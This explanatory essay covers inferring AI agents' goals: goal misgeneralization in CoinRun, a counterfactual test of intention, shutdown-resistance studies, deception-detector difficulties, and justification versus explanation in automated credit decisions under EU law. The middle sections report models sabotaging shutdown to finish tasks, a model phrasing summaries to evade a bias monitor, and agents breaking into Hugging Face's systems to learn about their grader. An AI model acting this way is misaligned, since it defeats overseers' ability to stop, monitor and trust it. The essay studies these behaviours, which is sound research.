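Their argument concerns people, whereas engineers know more about a trained agent than how it behaves. They know that training made actions with higher returns more probable, so they can reasonably treat the agent as competent at something. They can also look inside the network for representations of outcomes, as the Sokoban researchers did. But if several goals would have earned the same reward, they can't tell from this knowledge which one the agent acquired.

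### Moving the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably, but they would have behaved the same way if they were trying to reach the right-hand end of the level or the wall.

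The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still coping with the obstacles. Further experiments suggested that their goal was "move right" rather than "move to the wall". The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the reward it was trained on. Their formal definition excludes agents that merely blunder about, because it requires that the agent's behaviour be more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is an unoptimised device.

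Counting the coins would have been misleading, because an agent that ignores them still runs into many of them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that when the coin could be anywhere, an agent trained in the standard way got it in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper also describes another agent that went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. Turning back is much better evidence of coin-seeking than a high score, because an agent that is only trying to move right has no reason to do it.

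Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than that, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level, so it may be slightly too strong to say that the agents ignore the coin.

Small changes in training can give an agent a different goal. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level later went for coins anywhere. Someone watching only ordinary levels would have had little chance of telling these agents from the ones that ran past the coin.

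In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of the trials they counted. Before that test, no one could have told from its behaviour whether it was after yellow things or lines, because it had never had to choose between them.

A third agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had learned to pursue keys, a means to the reward, even when extra keys were useless.

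An engineer who inferred an agent's goal from its estimates of future reward could get it wrong. In CoinRun, the part of the agent's network that estimates reward had learned to rely on a location, whereas the part that chooses actions had learned to move in a particular direction.

None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which assumes that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. Moving the coin only reveals more of that policy. An agent whose goal was to avoid the right-hand end of the level would also run past the coin if it were perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action for its goal. The experiment distinguishes between goals only if we assume that the agent is reasonably good at achieving its goal, which its handling of the obstacles makes plausible.

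### Would the agent still act if the outcome were certain?

The CoinRun researchers had to think of the rival goals first and then find a level that separated them. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that one can apply to any outcome of an action. An agent intended an outcome if some alternative action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the outcome too:

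value of the action taken ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the insurance were going to pay him anyway. He knew that the car would burn but did not intend it, because he would still want to start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car.

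The test also works on the delivery robot with separate rewards for delivery, time and collision risk, which gave left a value of 11 − 3 − 1 = 7 and right a value of 11 − 1 − 4 = 6. Suppose that staying at its charging point is worth 0, and that the trip's noise wakes a patient, which the rewards don't cover.

| Alternative to going left | What is certain to happen anyway | Value of the alternative | At least 7? |
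|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Nothing | 0 | No |
| Stay | The medicine arrives | 11 | Yes |
| Stay | The patient wakes | 0 | No |
| Go right | Nothing | 6 | No |
| Go right | The medicine arrives | 6 | No |
| Go right | Collision risk is as low as on the left | 9 | Yes |

The robot intended to deliver the medicine and did not intend to wake the patient. Delivering the medicine explains why it set out, but the risk of collision explains why it went left rather than right. The formal definition therefore includes a set of alternatives to compare with the agent's action, and whoever applies the test has to choose them.

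An agent may also act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity because she wants to help, look generous and get a tax deduction. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs 5, so giving is worth 9 − 5 = 4. If she were certain to get one of the benefits anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 3, so she would still give. If she were certain to get two, keeping it would be worth 6, and she would not give. The definition therefore allows sets of outcomes, but only if removing any outcome would make the set fail the test. Any two of the benefits form such a set, but no such set includes the mailing list.

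These values are what the agent expects, so its intentions depend on its beliefs. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Nervousness makes him lose control of the car, and he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was, so the test correctly implies that he did not intend to kill his uncle in this way. Davidson's example of the climber raised a similar problem.

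### From values to behaviour

An engineer usually can't read an agent's expectations, so Ward and colleagues offer a second version of the test, which checks only whether the agent changes its behaviour when someone fixes the outcome in advance. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to such interventions and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

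Real agents can fail this condition. A robot that has never had an errand cancelled might set off for the ward even after a porter has delivered the medicine, just as Adams's rats kept pressing the lever after long training. The test would then imply that the robot never intended to deliver anything. The test can also be too broad. A thermostat turns off the heating if the room is warm for some other reason, so by this test it intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more suitable the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

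They applied the behavioural version to the earlier CoinRun results. The agent trained only with coins at the far right still ran to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so they concluded that it had not intended to get the coin. The agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end, so they concluded that it had intended to get the coin. A coin in front of the agent is easy to get but not guaranteed, so a cleaner experiment would award the coin at the start and see whether the agent still ran to the end.

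They also tried the test on the language model GPT-4 in a handful of conversations. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. The researchers take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

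In a game, researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana. If the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana". By the test, it intended "monkey" as a means to "banana".

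In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test gives the odd result that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised their purpose from the start and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user had been explicit. Either way, the added sentence not only guaranteed an outcome but also changed the information GPT-4 was responding to, which is a risk whenever someone tests a language model by rewording its prompt.

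### Why some models resist shutdown

Ward and colleagues also discuss a robot that resists being switched off because it has not yet fetched the coffee. If the coffee were certain to arrive anyway, this robot would have no reason to resist, whereas a robot that valued staying on for its own sake would still resist.

Researchers have had to make this distinction for real language models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports experiments by Palisade Research in which a model works through maths problems and learns partway through that its machine will shut down if it asks for the next one. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit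 instruction not to interfere.

The models differed greatly, and the wording and position of the instruction to allow shutdown mattered. To the researchers' surprise, models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, the general instructions that come before the user's message. A strong and stable wish to survive should not depend so much on these details, though a weak one might.

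A team at Google DeepMind looked for the motive in a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they told the model in advance that it must comply with a shutdown message, it did so immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 trials. In the others, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to complete its main task or save its progress. Compliance rose to 100 per cent when the team told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and stayed there when they added that they would wipe Gemini's files and replace it with a newer model. The same clarification eliminated resistance in 500 trials each with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

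This is good evidence that Gemini had been trying to finish the task, but it isn't quite the test that Ward and colleagues propose. The new instruction told the model that the maths problems mattered less than shutting down, but it did not guarantee that anyone would finish them. A model with a mild preference for staying on might also obey such a clear order. In an experiment closer to the proposed test, the team went back to the original instructions but asked the model to shut down only after it had submitted its answers. With the supposed reason for resisting gone, the model complied every time.

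One could learn more about the model's goal by interrupting it halfway through the problems and telling it that another program would finish them and submit the answers. A model whose only goal was to get the answers submitted should then allow the shutdown. If it resisted, it might value continuing to run, but it might also have understood its task as solving the problems itself.

The Google DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive, though they did not rule out a weak preference for survival. They also found that Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions worked less well than their own, so success seems to depend on the wording.

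Some critics of this conclusion accept the explanation but don't find it reassuring. An agent that has been switched off can complete almost no task, so a capable agent may resist shutdown whatever goal it has been given. It can work out anew in each conversation that staying on would help, without any lasting desire to survive. The same reasoning could lead it to acquire money or access that nobody meant it to have.

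The usual reply is that developers can tell the model what takes priority, as the Google DeepMind team did. If a model reliably obeys such instructions, its developers can use them to prevent the behaviour, which they couldn't do if it had a fixed goal of its own. The critics answer that nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. Both sides agree that Gemini was probably trying to finish the task. They disagree about what it would do when its instructions don't mention the harmful means, and an experiment whose instructions explicitly mention shutdown provides little evidence about that.

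### Strategy, habit or role

Gemini's reasoning also makes its goal hard to identify. In a third of the cases where it did not immediately comply with the original instructions, its reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. If Gemini treated the whole situation as a puzzle, it may have sabotaged the shutdown to solve the puzzle.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe this problem for research on deception. When a prompt asks a model to play a dishonest character, it is unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is only following instructions in a story. A prompt may also change what a model believes, so that an apparent lie is an honest mistake.

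Behaviour can look strategic when it is only a conditioned response. A dog that whines at the door when it wants to play may have learned only that whining opens the door, even if it seems to be tricking its owner into thinking it needs the toilet. One could test this by seeing how the dog reacts when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it probably isn't trying to affect what the owner believes.

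One example from Smith and colleagues is a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide the real basis of its decisions, or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle it.

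An experimenter could first test for intention by telling the model that no monitor will read the summary. If the model then mentions nationality openly, it was probably using the critical language to avoid detection. If it keeps using that language, habit is the better explanation, although a model that didn't believe the experimenter would do the same. One such result can't rule out every alternative, and Smith and colleagues recommend testing a model in a range of closely related situations that change its beliefs in different ways.

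### After an incident

Someone investigating a failure may have only one episode to explain. If a delivery robot has hit someone, the investigator can load a saved copy of its network, recreate the camera images, and change them one at a time to see whether the robot acts differently. This is harder when many agents have influenced one another over several days, or when the investigator can't run the model. She then has to rely on records, including any reasoning the agents wrote, which may leave out what influenced their actions.

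In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but they could not query the main model involved. They used AI tools to classify the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The tools classified 97 agents as wanting information about the program that would score their test, and about 60 per cent as having this as their primary motive. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones.

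## Can a justification be good if it was not the agent's reason?

People who investigate an attack by AI agents want to know what the agents were trying to achieve. Someone who was refused a loan may care more about whether the refusal was right, and the bank can sometimes show that it was without knowing what its model responded to.

Suppose Nora asks a bank to lend her €20,000. The bank's neural network estimates a 12 per cent chance that she will fail to repay, and the bank refuses her because it rejects everyone above 8 per cent. When Nora complains, a loan officer checks her file and finds that repayments on her existing debts take 45 per cent of her income. The bank's written policy sets a limit of 40 per cent, because people with heavier debts more often fall behind. The officer writes to Nora that she already owes too much.

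The figure is correct, and it counts against lending to Nora. But the officer hasn't checked what raised the network's estimate. It may have been her debts, another customer's default that a clerk entered in her file by mistake, or the two years she spent out of work, at home with a small child. In the bank's records, most people with such a gap are women. Nora would get the same letter in each case.

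### The argument for justifiability

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that what matters to people in Nora's position is a right to a justification rather than an explanation. On their account, an automated decision is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. Such a case consists of normative reasons, so the bank can make it without looking inside the network.

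They take this view partly because they think the usual explanations fail. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple formula to a network's behaviour around one applicant. Nora might learn from the formula that a higher income would have got her the loan. Another applicant's formula could have quite different weights, because a straight line can match a curve near one point but not along its whole length. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation. It doesn't give the network's motivating reason, though people expect it to, and it is not a good normative reason either, because software produces it without any moral reasoning.

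This may be too pessimistic about Nora's case. Babic and colleagues mainly discuss models that process images, genetic data or whole medical records. A loan application might have only forty entries, so the bank can fill in the two missing years, run the network again, and see whether the estimate drops below 8 per cent.

They also argue that trust doesn't depend on understanding. Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent formula for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this formula would trust it less. But the example also shows why patients might want an explanation, since someone who heard only about the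 sound parts of the formula wouldn't learn about the car.

Babic and colleagues' main analogy is with appeal courts. An American appeals judge typically accepts the facts as the trial court found them, then checks the trial judge's opinion for legal errors and unsound reasons. She doesn't ask, for example, whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor tends to favour the police. Several legal arguments can lead to the same verdict, and the trial judge may not know what really led her to it.

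The analogy doesn't fit Nora's letter very well. A trial judge knows she has to write an opinion that supports her verdict, which may make her more careful. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, point out that a duty to give reasons improves human decisions through social pressure, which has no effect on a machine. The loan officer wrote her letter only after the network had produced its estimate. Babic and colleagues also admit an exception, since evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter on appeal. A bribed judge's written reasons might be as sound as an honest judge's, so sound reasons are not always enough.

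A full justification would require more than the officer's letter. Babic and colleagues describe a queue of 100 people waiting for a kidney. The first 50 are white patients, all older and in poor health, and the other 50 are healthy young Black patients. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th. It is hard to see how the hospital could justify his place, though someone might try if a fair lottery had produced the order. To judge one person's treatment, we therefore have to consider how the system treats others, how it arrived at the order, or both.

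### Justifying the whole system

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also want institutions to give justifications. Unlike the officer's letter, a justification in their sense describes the norms and values that guide the use of a system. They distinguish it from generated text that merely rationalises one of the model's decisions.

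One of Kolářová and Schmude's examples is a system the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. They drafted two information sheets for the people it would rate. One sets out arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm them, and the other lists the ethical principles behind the system's development. A bank could similarly tell applicants why it uses a network, what it counts as an acceptable risk, and what critics say about this. Kolářová and Schmude want such texts to invite objections and to suit their readers. They expect people who accept an institution's aims to accept an unfavourable decision more easily.

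They don't propose to replace explanations. Following earlier work, they say that a good account of a decision gives the institution's goals and a record showing that the institution kept to them. If the bank tells applicants that gender plays no part in its decisions, it needs evidence that neither gender nor a stand-in for gender affects the network's estimates. The bank could choose its principles without studying the network, but it would have to study the network to show that it follows them.

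### How easily a bank can find a reason

Suppose the bank's policy lists 20 sound grounds for caution, from heavy debts to a recent change of job. If each applies to one applicant in ten, independently of the others, the share of applicants with at least one of them is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A loan officer who looks for grounds after the network refuses an applicant will find them for almost nine applicants in ten, even if the network refuses people at random. The bank must be lending to many people whose applications have similar defects, or it would have few customers.

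Nora's debts are thus a weak justification unless the bank also applies the 40 per cent limit to other applicants. If it lent to 300 people above the limit last year, the officer has given a reason for caution but not for treating Nora differently from them. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that people can give false justifications, but reply that a bank that has to state a ground gives others something to scrutinise. That is true, but Nora can't scrutinise that ground alone, because she doesn't have the other applicants' files.

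A bank can also cite sound reasons to hide a forbidden one. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant who is told she would have got her loan if she had earned more than $3,000, had ten more years in her job and asked for $100,000 less. To look fair, the bank deliberately withholds a shorter answer, that it would have accepted her if she were a man. Both answers correctly describe the model.

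Martens and colleagues also distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. The officer's letter explains the second. It becomes deceptive if she writes "we refused your application because of your debts", since she hasn't investigated why the system refused it.

### Reasons or results

According to Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, people may want an explanation to judge whether a decision was fair, to improve their chances next time, or to find out whether a system harms society. For these purposes they need to know what made a difference, meaning a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. If Nora's debts made no difference to the network's estimate, paying them off may not get her a loan from the same network.

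An explanation can correctly identify the factor that made the difference to a decision but omit why that factor counted. In one of Taylor's examples, a bank tells a mortgage applicant that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. Loan history might count because it shows that someone handles credit responsibly, or only because it correlates with wealth. The second basis is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality, but the applicant can't tell from the bank's explanation which one applied.

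Taylor doubts that anyone can reliably extract such reasons from opaque systems, or that it even makes sense to ask an automated system for its reasons. She does not conclude that applicants have a right to them, and recommends judging these systems by their results instead. If a bank's decisions consistently favour the rich, that is reason enough to object, whatever produced them.

Suppose that among applicants whose debts exceed the limit, Nora's bank refuses 90 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men. The debts can't explain this difference, and an auditor can find it from the results without examining the network. But the same audit would miss another customer's default mistakenly recorded in one woman's file. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on results can protect individuals' control over their lives.

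An unequal result also needs interpreting. Babic and colleagues discuss a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may still be defensible if the white patients are sicker, but it may no longer justify the refusals if doctors more often miss the illness in Black patients. The hospital has to find the cause of the disparity before it can say whether the refusals were justified. This weakens the claim that a decision can be justified without being explained, although the explanation may lie in the hospital's diagnoses rather than in the inner workings of a model.

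### A person who decides every refusal

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that an accurate system doesn't guarantee good decisions when people have to work with it, against philosophers who think a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent with help from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters made worse decisions with a system that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate. They put in less effort with the better system.

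Explanations would not necessarily have helped. Buijsman acknowledges that common methods, such as listing important features, have brought little or no improvement in experiments. In a few studies, however, explanations designed for a particular task to make the system's answers easier to check did reduce excessive reliance.

His stronger argument concerns applicants who dispute the reasoning behind a decision. Nora may agree with the bank about every fact in her file and still think it drew the wrong conclusion from her two years at home. She can't object to that inference if she doesn't know anyone or anything made it. Similarly, the bank's engineers can't make a targeted repair without some idea of why the network went wrong.

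Buijsman's solution is to let the network approve cases but never refuse them. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Since only a person can refuse a claim, the insurer can always explain a refusal by giving that person's reasons. If Nora's bank worked this way, an officer who didn't know the network's estimate would have examined her application, found the debts and refused the loan. The debts would then be both a justification for the refusal and the officer's actual reason.

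This is an improvement, but the network would still decide which applications an officer reviews. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 10 per cent of each group have debts above the limit. The network sends half of the women and a fifth of the men to an officer, regardless of their debts, and the bank automatically lends to everyone else. An officer who applies the limit perfectly would refuse 50 women and 20 men. Each refusal would have a sound and honest reason, yet women would be two and a half times as likely to be refused. To detect this, the bank would have to examine the network's approvals as well as the officer's refusals.

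### What European law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a similar dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost €10 a month, and the customer's credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

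The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that this includes an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A summary published by IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, adds that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the automated process used. The explanation must also enable them to challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

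Nora's letter doesn't meet this standard unless the debts were part of the procedure that produced her estimate. The word "actually" excludes grounds that the bank could have applied but didn't. The standard doesn't require the bank to publish its network. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a company that claims the information is a trade secret may have to give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

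Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right could also help an applicant whom an officer refused after seeing the network's estimate. The article's wording is less explicit than the Court's about what was actually applied. Still, debts that an officer discovered only after the refusal are hard to describe as elements of the decision the bank had taken.

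Nora can use the GDPR now, but it is less clear whether she can already rely on Article 86. The AI Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026). However, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*), which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Their new deadline is 2 December 2027, which Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* describes as the final backstop in the Commission's proposal. Article 86 is separate from the requirements for building and operating high-risk systems, so it may apply already. But it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a bank might argue that this classification depends on the postponed rules.

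### Which purposes need the true reason?

The officer's letter justifies the refusal equally well whichever of the possible causes raised Nora's estimate, as long as the bank applies its limit consistently. But she and the bank should respond differently to each cause.

| What raised the estimate | What Nora could do | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| Her debts | Pay some of them off | Nothing, if the network weighs debts sensibly |
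| Another customer's default | Have the entry removed | Correct her file and look for similar errors |
| Her two years at home | Object to the use of a stand-in for gender | Change the network and review earlier refusals |

To contest whether the refusal was right, Nora needs to know the bank's grounds and have some evidence that it applies them to everyone. She could then argue, for example, that the officer counted a debt she had already repaid. To contest how the bank reached its decision, she needs to know what the network responded to. Otherwise she might win the argument about her debts and still have a false default in her file the next time she applies.

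Correcting the network almost always requires knowing the true reason for its decision, or at least having a good idea of it. The bank could retrain the network until women's and men's refusal rates matched, but if it didn't know that career breaks were the problem, it might lower the estimates for women without such breaks and leave Nora's unchanged. The engineers need more detail than Nora does, and the bank may have grounds for not telling customers everything. Martens and colleagues mention a credit card company whose detailed explanations of its fraud warnings let fraudsters learn how to avoid them.

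Justifiability helps most when the purpose is trust. If the network has predicted defaults accurately for years and audits find no unfair pattern, the bank can reasonably rely on it for similar applicants without knowing how it works, as doctors rely on paracetamol. As with the delivery robot, the true reason matters when conditions change, for example if the network treats jobs in a certain industry as safe and that industry collapses. A convincing letter is poor evidence that a system deserves trust, since listeners also liked the invented rationales for the frog's moves in Frogger. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think machine explanations are well suited to building trust in a system but do little for due process, and they consider this combination dangerous.

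Blame depends on what each person did and could have known, as Baum and colleagues argued in the case of the manager who relies on a ranking system. Babic and colleagues hold that if an algorithmic decision is unjustified, the people responsible for it are blameworthy. This leaves open how to judge a correct refusal that the network reached on a forbidden basis. If a consistent debt limit would have ruled Nora out anyway, she has not lost a loan she should have had. But the bank has still counted something against her that it had no right to consider. It may also have refused other women with the same gap in their work history but debts well below the limit, and it can't identify them until it knows what the network responded to.
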